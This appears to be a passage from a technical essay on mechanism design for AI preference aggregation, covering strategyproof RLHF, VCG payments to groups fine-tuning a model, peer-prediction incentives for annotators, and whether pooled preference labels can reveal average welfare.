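Voting on each subject separately can still leave everybody worse off. Suppose three people use a model for medicine, law and politics. Each person gains 1 if the model is cautious on one subject, which is different for each person. They also gain 0.2 for each of the other two subjects on which the model is direct.

| Rule | Result | Gain for each person |
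|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each subject | direct on all three | 0.4 |
| Random dictatorship | cautious on one subject, drawn at random | 0.6 on average |
| Direct only with more than five sixths of the votes | cautious on all three | 1 |

On each subject, two people with little at stake outvote one with a lot, and since everybody is in that minority once, everybody loses overall. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook, gives the general result for yes-or-no issues. If preferences are *separable*, meaning that what a person wants on one issue doesn't depend on the outcomes of the others, then the strategyproof rules under which every combination of outcomes can win are those that decide each issue by its own vote. These rules are generally not Pareto efficient. Here, the developer can avoid this loss with a higher threshold if it knows that caution is worth five times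 as much to those who want it, or by linking the subjects and giving each person one claim to use across them.

The chapter also warns that preferences about AI models often aren't separable. A very helpful answer may carry some risk of harm, so how helpful someone wants a model to be can depend on how it handles risk.

### A learner that uses medians

The rules so far take reported preferences as given. In training, the developer must estimate preferences from noisy labels, and errors in the estimates can create new reasons to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem. It describes each answer by numerical features and assumes that every labeller's reward is a weighted sum of those features. Labellers care about the final model and may label as if they had different weights.

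In one of their examples, the model can give answer A, with features (½, ½), or answer B, with features (¾, 0). The first labeller cares only about the first feature and the second only about the second. If both label honestly, A is worth 1 in total, ½ to each labeller, and B is worth ¾ in total, so the model gives A. If the first labeller instead labels as if they disliked the second feature as much as they like the first, they cancel the second labeller's influence and the model switches to B. The first labeller then gets ¾ instead of ½, and the second gets 0 instead of ½.

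A single strategic labeller can do much more damage than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under an existing method that maximises estimated total welfare, one labeller can reduce welfare almost to nothing by exaggerating their views on a feature nobody cares about.

Requiring strict strategyproofness can also greatly reduce average welfare. They prove that, with $k$ labellers and no further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare. The proof converts the training problem into a vote and then applies the results of Gibbard and Satterthwaite. Suppose each of 40 labellers has a different favourite style, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and a compromise style is worth 0.9 to everybody. Random dictatorship, which picks the favourite of a randomly drawn labeller, gives an average welfare of 1/40, or 0.025,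 while the compromise gives 0.9.

The proposed method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, gives up strict strategyproofness to avoid this loss. A maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the set of feature weights that makes a person's labels most probable.

1. Fit a separate reward for each labeller, using only that person's labels.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that the labels leave plausible.
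3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers, and repeat this for every combination of plausible weights.
4. Choose the policy whose welfare is highest when judged by the least favourable of those medians.

The method relies on the strong assumption that the developer can adjust the average level of each feature independently of the others. This is false in the example with A and B, because getting more of the first feature means giving up the second. If the model could have ¾ of the first feature and ½ of the second, the first labeller would have no reason to lie about the second. When the assumption holds, each feature is a separate decision on a single scale, and the median protects it against lying, as Moulin's result describes.

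Write $d$ for the number of features and $n$ for the number of labels from each person. Leaving out logarithmic factors, a labeller can gain from lying by at most a constant times

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{d/n},$$

where $\kappa_i$ is larger if that person's comparisons cover the possible behaviours poorly. Collecting four times as many labels halves the limit. The comparisons have to cover every behaviour that a lie might lead to, which is more than ordinary RLHF guarantees need, since those depend only on how well the data cover the best policy.

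If everybody is honest, the loss of average welfare is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{d/k}+k\,C\sqrt{d/n},$$

where $C$ measures how poorly the data cover the best policy. The first term is the cost of using a median in place of an average, and the second comes from estimation error. The factor $k$ in the second term makes large panels expensive. Doubling the number of labellers without increasing that term takes four times as many labels from each of them, or eight times as many in total. The developer must also keep a record of who gave each label, which pooling throws away.

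The first term shrinks as the panel grows only if the median of people's weights approaches their average, as it does when tastes are spread symmetrically. Tastes aren't symmetric in the two-behaviour example. If the single feature is directness, 60% of people have a weight of 0.2 and 40% have a weight of −1. The average is −0.28, which favours caution, but the median is 0.2 however many people the developer asks. The method would therefore train the direct model and give an average welfare of 0.12. Its welfare guarantee fails for this population, although its incentive guarantee still holds.

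### Do annotators misreport on purpose?

None of these works documents annotators misreporting to steer a model. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that annotators might do so to reinforce narratives they favour, and *Aggregation* lists strategic annotation among the reasons labels may fail to reveal preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues use real choices and assume they are honest.

Today's paid annotators have little reason to lie to influence the model. Most aren't affected by its answers, and one person's labels are a small part of a large dataset. A welfare objective, however, requires asking people because they have something at stake, which also gives them a reason to exaggerate. An organised group of such people that supplies many labels would also have enough influence to affect the model.

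Exaggeration would also be hard to detect. In the kidney data, people who saw the same comparison twice changed their answer 6.9% of the time, which is ordinary inconsistency. Someone who exaggerates chooses the same side every time, so a developer who removes annotators for contradicting themselves would keep the exaggerators.

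## Honest reports with payments

People are tempted to exaggerate how much they care when they pay nothing for doing so. If payments are possible, a developer can charge each person for the loss their report causes everyone else, and then nobody gains by exaggerating.

### Charging people for the harm to others

The idea comes from auctions. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey proposed selling an item to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. Your bid then determines whether you win but not what you pay, so you can't do better than by bidding what the item is worth to you. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended this to other collective decisions in the early 1970s, and economists call the result the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism.

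Write $v_i(a)$ for the value, in money, that person $i$ puts on behaviour $a$. The mechanism assumes that someone who gets behaviour $a$ and pays $t_i$ ends up with $v_i(a)-t_i$, a form of preference known as *quasilinear*. Everybody reports their values, the developer trains the behaviour $a^*$ with the highest reported total, and person $i$ pays

$$t_i=\max_b\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(b)-\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(a^*).$$

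The first term is the most the others could have had in total if person $i$ had not taken part, and the second is the total they actually get. The difference is the harm that person $i$'s participation does to them.

Suppose two people mildly prefer a direct model and one person strongly prefers a cautious one. Assume for now that a unit of welfare is worth a unit of money to each of them. Directness is worth 0.4 in total and caution is worth 1, so the model is cautious. Without the strong person, the model would have been direct, which is worth 0.4 to the other two. The strong person therefore pays 0.4 and keeps a net gain of 0.6. The mild people pay nothing, because the model would have been cautious without either of them.

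If one mild person claimed 0.9, directness would win by 1.1 to 1, but that person would owe 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for a gain of 0.2. The strong person can't save money by claiming less either, because they would pay 0.4 for any claim above 0.4 and lose the cautious model with any lower claim.

Nisan gives the general proof in a chapter that introduces mechanism design to computer scientists. Person $i$'s value minus their payment equals the total value to everybody, including person $i$, minus the first term in the formula, which person $i$'s report can't affect. So person $i$ wants the developer to maximise the true total, and an honest report lets the developer do that. If all values are zero or more, nobody pays more than they gain.

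Payments also help when one person gains 0.2 from directness and another has a stake in caution of either 1 or 0.1. The best rule without payments, always being cautious, gave an expected total of 0.55. Under VCG, the second person must pay 0.2 for caution, which is worthwhile only at the higher stake, and the expected total rises to 0.6. Unlike the effort of filling in a long form, the money isn't wasted if it goes to someone who can use it.

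### Adding welfare weights

An *affine maximiser* is a rule that picks the behaviour with the highest value of

$$c_a+\sum_i w_i\,v_i(a),$$

where $w_i$ is person $i$'s weight and $c_a$ is a constant that the developer attaches to behaviour $a$. *Mechanisms with Payments*, a set of lecture notes, shows how to extend the VCG payment to these rules. With everyone else's best alternative as the baseline, it becomes

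$$t_i=\frac{1}{w_i}\Big[\max_b\Big(c_b+\sum_{j\neq i}w_j v_j(b)\Big)-\Big(c_{a^*}+\sum_{j\neq i}w_j v_j(a^*)\Big)\Big].$$

The bracketed term is the harm to others, measured by the weighted objective. Dividing by $w_i$ converts that harm into person $i$'s own money. In the table, the strong person has a weight of 1, the constants are zero, and the weight on each of the two mild people varies.

| Weight on each mild person | Score for directness | Score for caution | Payments |
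|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 | the strong person pays 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | the strong person pays 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1 | each mild person pays 0.05 |

Raising the mild people's weight raises the price of caution for the strong person, until at a weight of 2.5 the price equals the full value they place on caution. At a weight of 4, the direct model wins. Each mild person's report is then decisive, because without it caution would beat directness by 1 to 0.8. Each mild person therefore pays that gap of 0.2 divided by their weight of 4, which is 0.05.

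Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that every strategyproof rule with payments is an affine maximiser if there are at least three behaviours, any of them can win, and people may hold any values. The developer must therefore fix the weights before anyone reports, and so can use ex ante weights but not interim ones, which vary with a person's type.

When there are only two behaviours, payments can induce honest reports under a wider range of rules. *Mechanisms with Payments* shows that they can do so for any rule under which a behaviour never loses because a stakeholder values it more. A rule that gives mild types a weight of 4 and strong types a weight of 1 meets this condition, so a developer choosing between directness and caution could use it.

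### Balancing the budget

Under VCG, the developer collects 0.4 from the strong person. If it split this money equally between the two mild people, either could gain by exaggerating. A mild person who claimed 0.4 instead of 0.2 would raise the strong person's payment to 0.6 and their own share from 0.2 to 0.3. To keep reports honest, the money has to go to somebody whose share doesn't depend on what they report. If the developer keeps it, the developer profits when its stakeholders disagree.

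The payments can also fail to cover the developer's costs. Suppose three people each value an improvement at 0.4, and the training run costs 1. The improvement is worth having because its total value is 1.2, but each person pays only the part of the cost that the others' values don't cover, which is 0.2. The developer collects 0.6 and has to find the other 0.4. Nisan shows that pivot payments for a public project almost always fall short like this.

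The *expected-externality mechanism* balances the budget exactly. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet proposed it in 1979, as did Kenneth Arrow. It charges people for the harm that their report does to others *on average*, given how likely each type is, instead of the harm it turns out to do. Let

$$e_i(\hat\theta_i)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j\neq i}v_j\big(a^*(\hat\theta_i,\theta_{-i})\big)\Big]$$

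be the total value that the others can expect when person $i$ reports $\hat\theta_i$ and they report honestly. Person $i$ receives this amount, and pays an equal share of what each other person receives:

$$t_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}e_j(\hat\theta_j)-e_i(\hat\theta_i).$$

Added over everybody, each $e_i$ appears once as a receipt and once as a cost, so the payments sum to zero.

In the earlier example, three people each have a 60% chance of being mild, and the model is direct only if all three are. A mild report gives the other two people an expected 0.944, and a strong report gives them 0.8. A strong report therefore costs 0.144, which is the 36% chance that both others are mild times the 0.4 they would lose. If only one person is strong, that person pays 0.144 and each mild person receives 0.072. Neither type wants to lie, because a mild person who posed as strong would pay 0.144 for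 a worse model, and a strong person expects to gain 0.36 from an honest report.

In return, the mechanism loses strategyproofness, because honesty is best only for people who share the developer's estimate of how likely each type is. A strong person who thought there was only a 10% chance that both others were mild would pose as mild, to save 0.144 at an expected loss of 0.1. The formula also assumes that people's types are independent, and in general it may leave somebody worse off than if they had not taken part. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) notes that theorists usually assume the designer knows the probability of each type, and proposes learning these probabilities over repeated rounds, assuming that participants care only about their reward in the current round.

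### Fine-tuning a model for paying groups

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies VCG to training. In its setting, a company fine-tunes one model for several groups, such as hospitals in the same city with different specialities. Each group reports a reward model and how many members it has. A member's value for a trained model is the average reward of the model's answers.

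The company then looks for the model that maximises

$$\sum_i w_i\,v_i(\pi)-D(\pi,\pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where $w_i$ is the size of group $i$, $v_i(\pi)$ is a member's value for policy $\pi$, and $D$ is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, such as the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF. The payment is the affine maximiser's, with each group as one participant and the drift penalty in place of the constant $c_a$. Group $i$ pays the difference between the best score the company could have achieved for the other groups alone and the score that the final model achieves for them, with the drift penalty included in both.

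Sun and colleagues prove that, without payments, a group can always gain by understating its value for its least favourite answer if it values at least two answers differently and none at zero. With the payments, each group does best by reporting its rewards and size honestly, whatever the other groups report, and no group ends up with a net value below zero. Under a KL penalty, the payment rule is also unique up to a lump sum that doesn't depend on the group's own report, so the company can shift lump sums between groups but can't change how much extra a group pays for exaggerating.

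Sun and colleagues tested this on Llama-2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023. In one task the two groups valued harmlessness and humour, and in the other they valued the quality of a summary and its faithfulness to the source. Retraining the model for every possible report would have taken too much computation, so they trained one model for each reward, blended the models' parameters in various proportions and chose the best blend for each set of reports. A group that inflated its size, or exaggerated its differences from the other group, got a model it liked better but lost more in payments than it gained.

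They also simulated three groups, who valued helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, using scores from another study. The table follows the helpfulness group.

| True group sizes | Size the first group claims | Its value for the model | Value minus payment | Total over all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | true size | 2.66 | 0.57 | 3.08 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1.5 times | 3.00 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 4, 5, 3 | true size | 1.05 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
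| 4, 5, 3 | double | 3.54 | −1.83 | 4.68 |

Honesty came out best, as expected, because the theorem guarantees this whenever the company picks the best option from a fixed list. The more useful finding is how much a lie could change the outcome without payments. The group in the last row more than tripled its own value by doubling its claimed size, which cut the total by a third. The groups were reward models, so no people made reports or payments.

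In their experiments, Sun and colleagues rescaled all rewards to run from 0 to 1, which hides how much a group has at stake. Their theory would let a mild group report rewards of 1 for directness and 0.8 for caution, but after rescaling, this mild preference looks as strong as any other. If the two mild people form one group and the strong person another, directness wins by 2 to 1 and the mild group owes 1, though directness is worth only 0.4 more to them than caution. The honesty theorem assumes that rewards are already amounts of money. A company could fix the problem by asking groups for money values directly, and the VCG proof would still hold.

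Training errors weaken the guarantee but don't remove it. Sun and colleagues show that if the company's rewards are within $\varepsilon$ of those the groups reported, a group can gain at most $2w_i\varepsilon$ by lying. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) covers the case where the optimiser misses the best outcome. With VCG payments, an advertiser's expected gain from lying is then at most the difference between the best possible total and the expected total.

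The extra training needed to calculate payments is a bigger obstacle. To price each group's influence, the company must know how good a model it could have trained without that group, so ten groups require ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company could use checkpoints saved during the main run as the alternatives, which needs no extra training but makes honest reporting only approximately each group's best strategy. Or it could start a separate run for each group and stop it early, which keeps honest reporting the best strategy but may leave the company paying the groups. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) replaces payments with adjustments to the weight on each worker's feedback over repeated rounds, because settling a payment with a phone user for every query is expensive.

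### Paying annotators to take care

VCG removes the reason to lie, but it gives people little reason to think before they answer. Among a thousand people in the usual proportions, directness totals 120 and caution 400. No single report can change that result, so nobody pays anything, even for a careless answer.

The same problem is worse with paid annotators, because they may not care about the result at all. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for their judgements: they may extend the designers' own judgement, supply evidence about some fact, or have authority over how the model should behave. In the first two roles, a good label is mostly a careful one. VCG charges make sense only in the third, where people's own preferences are supposed to count. VCG also charges stakeholders for influence, whereas a developer pays annotators for work.

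A developer can't see how hard an annotator has thought. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats effort as a hidden choice and encourages high-quality annotations with golden questions, which are comparisons with known answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preferences may have no known answer. The finished model's performance is also only a noisy sign of one person's effort.

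Peer prediction gets around this by paying annotators according to how their labels relate to other people's. One scheme for binary labels pays two annotators for agreeing on a comparison they both label, minus their rate of agreement across different comparisons. Suppose each comparison has a better answer, equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a careful annotator spots it 80% of the time. Two careful annotators agree on 68% of shared comparisons and 50% of unrelated ones, for an average score of 0.18. Two who always click left agree 100% of the time in both cases and score zero. If reading the answers costs an annotator 5 cents' worth of effort for each comparison, a bonus of 28 cents per unit of score is just enough to make reading worthwhile.

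*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extends this to labels with more than two values. Under its mechanism, no other pattern of behaviour earns more in equilibrium than honesty, and honesty earns strictly more than skipping the effort. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) pursues a similar guarantee for pairwise comparisons, except that payments would be the same if everybody systematically swapped their labels, because the swapped labels would be just as closely related as honest ones.

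Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, combine effort and honesty in one principal–agent model. The developer is the principal and the annotators are the agents, who choose both how much effort to put in and whether to report what they find. The model keeps the assumptions about labels that reward models already use. Manyika and colleagues want a payment scheme to have three properties:

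- *Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility* is meant to stop annotators from settling into a pattern of labels that ignores the answers.
- *ω-Bayes–Nash Incentive Compatibility* is a version of Bayesian incentive compatibility.
- *Effort Competitiveness* concerns whether the scheme rewards effort.

They propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement and say they hope to prove it has all three. It is still a research plan, so developers can't rely on it yet.

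Peer payments can reward dishonest labels when people's values differ. In the two-behaviour example, an honest mild person agrees with a randomly chosen peer 60% of the time, and an honest strong person 40% of the time. If the developer paid for plain agreement, strong people would earn more by labelling as if they were mild. Subtracting agreement across different comparisons removes that incentive if each person has the same preference on every prompt, but then all honest labels score zero, as do the labels of someone who always clicks "direct" without reading.

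*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) argues against peer payments even where a right answer exists. If the developer can check some labels itself, it can pay for accuracy on those and ignore whether annotators agree with their peers. Many peer schemes also need checking, because they have equilibria in which everybody gives the same lazy answer. Making honesty the most profitable equilibrium in those schemes takes at least as much checking as paying for accuracy alone. Spot checks therefore look like the better choice for factual comparisons. Where annotators disagree about values, a flat fee at least doesn't pay the minority to hide its preferences.

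### When money is worth less to some people

In the VCG example, a unit of welfare was worth the same amount of money to everyone. *Mechanisms with Payments* remarks that quasilinear utility makes people's utilities comparable. Quasilinear utility does this by treating a dollar as the common unit, even if a dollar benefits some people more than others.

Suppose the two mild people are rich, and money matters one sixth as much to them as to the strong person. Directness is still worth 0.2 in welfare to each of them, but each would now pay 1.2 for it, so directness wins by 2.4 to 1. Neither mild person pays anything, because the other's 1.2 alone would have beaten the strong person's 1. Total welfare falls from 1 to 0.4, even though everybody reported honestly and the mechanism worked as designed.

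The rich pair could pay the strong person 1 in compensation and still be 1.4 better off. That would be a good defense of money values if the compensation happened, but VCG doesn't provide it.

Welfare weights are a better answer. A weight of 1/6 on the mild people's money converts it back into welfare, so caution wins again and the strong person pays 0.4. The developer has to base this weight on something people can't misstate, such as verified income, because anyone asked how much money matters to them would have a reason to exaggerate. Even with the right weights, a strong person who had only 0.3 to spend could not pay the 0.4.

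Replacing money with tokens, which everybody receives in equal numbers and nobody can buy, would remove the advantage of wealth. Elokda, Censi and colleagues recommend karma economies of this kind for sharing roads. But tokens, like a quota on important comparisons, can't show that one person has more at stake overall than another.

### Collusion, false identities and absent people

Two people with mild preferences and ordinary means can get the same result as the rich pair by agreeing to claim 1.2 each. Directness again wins by 2.4 to 1, and neither of them pays. The developer sees identical reports in both cases. Strategyproofness protects against one person lying alone, but not against a group coordinating its lies.

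Such a pact is risky because if one partner reports honestly, the other owes 0.8. Strangers would find it hard to arrange, but members of a profession or campaign group might not. If a developer knows that people belong to the same group, it can treat them as a single participant, as Sun and colleagues do. The mild pair would then owe 1 for a direct model that they value at 0.4, so lying would no longer benefit them.

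Someone with two accounts can collude without a partner. With one mild person and one strong one, the mild person can open a second account and claim 1.1 from each. Either claim alone beats the strong person's, so neither account pays. The payments of Sun and colleagues deter a group from overstating its size, but their theorem doesn't cover a group that registers twice. The remedy is to verify identities. This is easy when the participants are a dozen hospitals with contracts, but much harder for a public chatbot, where proving that each account belongs to a different person may compromise users' privacy.

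Affected parties who take no part are a more serious problem, because VCG charges people only for harm to other participants. If the strong person is an affected party who never hears about the mechanism, the two mild people get a direct model and pay nothing. The developer can represent absent people through the constants in the affine maximiser. With $c_a=1$ for caution, two mild people no longer outweigh the absent one, and a lone user who gained 1.5 from directness would have to pay 1 for it. The developer must estimate the constant from outside evidence, because payments can't elicit honest reports from people who don't take part.

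Absent people are also suitable recipients for the surplus, since they make no reports that the money could distort. But the surplus may not compensate them. With ten mild users, for example, directness wins by 2 to 1 and no single user's report changes the outcome, so the developer collects nothing to pass on.

An affected party who can take part might have a right to caution that others must pay them to give up. Suppose directness is worth 1.5 to a user and costs the affected party 1. To get honest reports from both, VCG charges the user 1 and pays the affected party 1.5, so the developer must supply the remaining 0.5. Nisan gives the same calculation for a buyer and a seller, and notes that the subsidy is unavoidable.

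## Whether preference data can meet the measurability restrictions

After a developer has chosen a rule and found a way to get honest answers, it still has to train on the records it keeps of those answers. If those records are pooled preference labels, they meet neither the information restriction nor the scale restriction. Under the information restriction, a rule can respond only to differences that appear in the records. Under the scale restriction, a rule can add or compare people's gains only if the numbers mean the same thing for each person.

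### Two populations with the same labels

Suppose the population might instead be one where the 40% who want caution are the same as in the two-behaviour example, but most of the other 60% have no preference. About 6% of the whole population gain 10 from a direct model, perhaps because they need plain instructions in emergencies. Everyone labels according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so people with no preference choose at random, and the 6% almost always choose directness.

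| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from directness | 60% gain 0.2 | 5.98% gain 10 |
| No preference | nobody | 54.02% |
| Gain from caution | 40% gain 1 | 40% gain 1 |
| Share of labels for directness | 43.75% | 43.75% |
| Average gain if the model is direct | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Average gain if the model is cautious | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The cautious model is better for the first population and the direct model is better for the second. A developer with unlimited anonymous labels would see 43.75% in both cases, so any rule that used only those labels would train the same model for both and could not maximise welfare in both. Compared with the better model for each population, the cautious model would lower welfare in the second by 0.20 per person, and the direct model would lower it in the first by 0.28. The best hedge is to be direct 42% of the time, which would lower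 welfare in either population by about 0.12 per person.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that this problem is general. If we multiply everyone's utilities in any population by 100, then add people with no preference until they make up 99% of the total, average welfare doesn't change, but the labels move close to an even split. In the first population, this would give directness 50.1% of the labels, although caution would still have higher average welfare (0.40 against 0.12). With larger multipliers, the labels approach coin tosses, whichever behaviour is better. So no method is guaranteed to beat chance at ranking answers by average welfare from anonymous labels.

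Asking people the same question twice would help. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, point out that an even split of labels could come from people who all waver, from two firm camps, or from people with no preference who were made to choose. They prove that repeated labels from the same annotators separate lasting disagreement from wavering. In both populations above, two randomly chosen people disagree 49.2% of the time. But people contradict themselves 45.4% of the time in the first population and 42.7% in the second, so a developer with enough repeated labels could tell the two apart. A "no preference" button would also work, if the 54% used it.

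The proof assumes that an annotator's second answer is independent of their first, so annotators who remember what they chose will look more decided than they are. Saravanan and colleagues' bounds require about 15,000 repeated pairs and 61,000 single labels to place one comparison correctly with 95% confidence when the true values lie 0.1 from the dividing lines. These are worst-case figures, and in their simulations 512 single labels and a few dozen of each other kind of data were usually enough. They tested the theory only on synthetic data.

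Repeated labels also measure how firmly people choose, but this measure becomes uninformative when stakes are high. If the 6% gained 6 from directness instead of 10, caution would be the better choice again, by 0.40 to 0.36. But those people would still choose directness more than 99.7% of the time, compared with 99.995% when they gained 10, so a developer would need a very large number of repeated labels to notice the difference.

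### The average across types

Shirali and colleagues study a developer who must train one model for several types of people. They argue that the developer should maximise the average reward across types, because other common objectives depend on where each type's reward scale has its zero, which can't be inferred from comparisons. Under mild conditions, a rule whose ranking stays the same wherever we put the zeros must be a weighted sum, which excludes maximin and the Nash product.

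The argument holds for any weights. Shirali and colleagues use equal weights because unequal ones would need a strong justification, though they accept that a policymaker might want to favour disadvantaged people. The common unit comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, which they apply to every type in the same way.

They mainly analyse *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF that trains the language model on the labels without fitting a separate reward model. Every policy is the best policy for some reward, so DPO looks for the policy whose implied reward would best explain the labels. But DPO assumes that a single reward explains everybody's labels. In effect, it treats the average of people's choice probabilities as the choice probability of an average person. In the two-behaviour example, the average gap is 0.28 in favour of caution, so an average person would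 choose directness 43.05% of the time, which is close to the true 43.75%. If we multiply all utilities by ten, the average person would choose directness 5.7% of the time, but the real share is 52.85%, so DPO finds a reward that favours directness.

DPO therefore ranks answers by their Borda scores, as RLHF does, and the ranking can depend on which answers people compared. Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions to estimate how often this matters. Changing how often each option came up for comparison could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. In half of the cases, shifting less than 23% of the probability between options was enough. These figures rely on estimated rewards because the respondents did not compare options in pairs.

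#### What a little information buys

Suppose the developer knows which pairs of labels came from the same person, and nothing else about who labelled what. It can then train a model to predict how often one person would make both of two given choices. Applied to the same comparison twice, this model estimates how much people's gains vary, which anonymous labels can't do. Shirali and colleagues use the estimate to correct DPO's prediction. If $\bar g$ is the average gain from one answer over another, the predicted share of labels for it becomes

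$$\sigma(\bar g)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar g)\,\mathrm{Var}(g).$$

The second term is the next term in a Taylor expansion, so it works well when people's gains are close together and can fail badly when they are far apart. The table applies it to the two-behaviour example, using the true variance.

| Share of labels for directness | Utilities as given | Utilities times ten |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the average gap alone | 43.05% | 5.7% |
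| Predicted with the correction | 43.63% | 88% |
| Actual | 43.75% | 52.85% |

The correction removes most of the error with the original utilities but overshoots with the larger ones. The overshoot is a serious weakness because pooled labels are most misleading when the stakes are large.

#### What full feedback buys

Now suppose that one person of every type labels every comparison. Shirali and colleagues prove that a developer can find the best policy by keeping only the comparisons on which all the types agree. This sounds perverse, but the algebra is simple. The probability that everybody independently chooses the same answer is a product of logistic terms. When we compare the probability of unanimity for one answer with that for the other, the denominators cancel and leave

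$$P(\text{all choose } y \mid \text{all agree})=\sigma\big(k\,\bar g\big),$$

where $k$ is the number of types and $\bar g$ is their average gain from $y$ over the alternative. The unanimous labels therefore reveal the average gain exactly.

If three mild people and two strong ones are each treated as a type, all five agree on 6.1% of comparisons, and they choose caution in 80% of those. Those odds correspond to a gap of 1.4, five times the true average of 0.28. With utilities ten times as large, almost all the unanimous labels favour caution, so the method gets the answer right where the Taylor correction fails. But the five people then agree on only one comparison in 590, so the developer would collect nearly 3,000 labels for each comparison it kept.

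Shirali and colleagues prove that if there are more than three types, and the loss depends on the prompt and answers only through the policy and the base model, then any loss that finds the best policy given enough data must ignore every comparison on which people disagree. A developer therefore has to accept a biased method, throw away most of its data, or stop training the policy directly on labels and instead fit a separate reward model for each type and average them. The last option uses all the labels, but the developer has to train and store a model per type and know which type each label came from.

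The unanimity method was tested on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, with three invented types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The learned reward agreed with the true average reward on 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training on anonymous labels. For DPO, the figures were 71.7% and 67.4%. The training data was built by redrawing the three types' labels for each comparison until all three matched. The method therefore had a full-sized dataset, and the test did not account for the labels it would normally discard.

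Other designs collect slightly more data from each person instead of a label from every type. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can identify the distribution of types under mild structural conditions, while a single comparison can't. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* finds that rankings of three or more answers, even incomplete ones, identify hidden types. These seem the easiest improvements on pooled labels, since OpenAI's contractors were already ranking several answers at a time in 2022. A developer would only have to keep each ranking whole rather than splitting it into anonymous pairs.

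### What fixes the units

Strength of preference matters even if the developer serves only one person. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example in which one model corrects a dangerous medical error and another improves the wording of two other answers. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, though the first is far more useful. They prove that no method based only on which answer somebody preferred can always find that person's favourite among the models a developer could train. Training involves such trade-offs all the time. In one of their DPO runs, the loss fell overall but rose on 27% of the tracked prompts.

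With several people, a developer also has to assume some link between their scales, and the five methods below each assume a different one.

**Choice noise.** Shirali and colleagues' method, like RLHF, infers strong preferences from consistent choices. This gives a common unit only if people with equal stakes are equally consistent. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everybody would reject an answer with an obvious spelling mistake, and just as many would reject dangerous health advice, even though the stakes differ. They also report that people's stated values don't follow the logistic curve, which they count as evidence against Bradley–Terry. That argument is weaker, because the formula describes the noise in a single comparison, not how stakes vary across prompts.

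Consistency also appears to differ between people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each annotator's judgements varied within a theme in PluriHarms, a dataset about harm. Most annotators were more consistent than chance, but their consistency varied widely, with no clear gap between good and bad annotators. Some of the variation within a theme may reflect real distinctions between items, but the rest probably doesn't depend only on how much people cared. Halpern and colleagues also mention response times as evidence of intensity, but using them would require a similar assumption about fast and slow readers.

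A developer could ask people to rate each answer out of five. Using these ratings assumes that people use the scale in the same way and that each step on it is worth the same. Whitfill and Slocum reject the second assumption because a score of 1 doesn't mean that an answer is one fifth as good as one scored 5. The first assumption is equally doubtful, because if everyone gives the best answer on offer a 5 and the worst a 1, the scores have the same fault as utilities rescaled to 0–1.

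A developer could ask people which of two gambles over model behaviours they prefer. If people obey expected utility theory, their choices give the kind of utilities that are summed in Harsanyi's theorem. But many people violate the theory's independence axiom when choosing between gambles, as economists have known since Maurice Allais's work in the 1950s. Small probabilities would cause particular trouble, because people find it hard to say whether they would accept a risk of one in a thousand or one in ten thousand. Even perfect answers would measure each person's preferences on a separate scale, so a developer couldn't use them to compare how strongly different people feel.

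**Willingness to pay.** Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with a better one, and collected more than 25,000 of these judgements in the CardinalPrefs dataset. The labellers said each item took about 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. The amounts look sensible. For example, a labeller offered 6.34 to replace a spreadsheet error message with a proper list of data structures, but only 0.13 for a slightly more informative description of the nuclear family.

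A reward trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a reward trained on plain choices. That is encouraging but not surprising, since the second reward was not trained on any amounts. The labellers didn't have to pay, so they could exaggerate freely. The method also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much they spend.

The more important problem for a welfare objective is that Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by that person's standard deviation. Doing so removes the difference between mild and strong preferences, so someone who offers 20 and 40 cents for two improvements looks identical to someone who offers \$1 and \$2. This doesn't matter for their purpose, because they treat all the labels as evidence about one set of preferences, the developer's. But a developer who wanted to compare how much people have at stake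 would have to keep the original amounts and correct for income.

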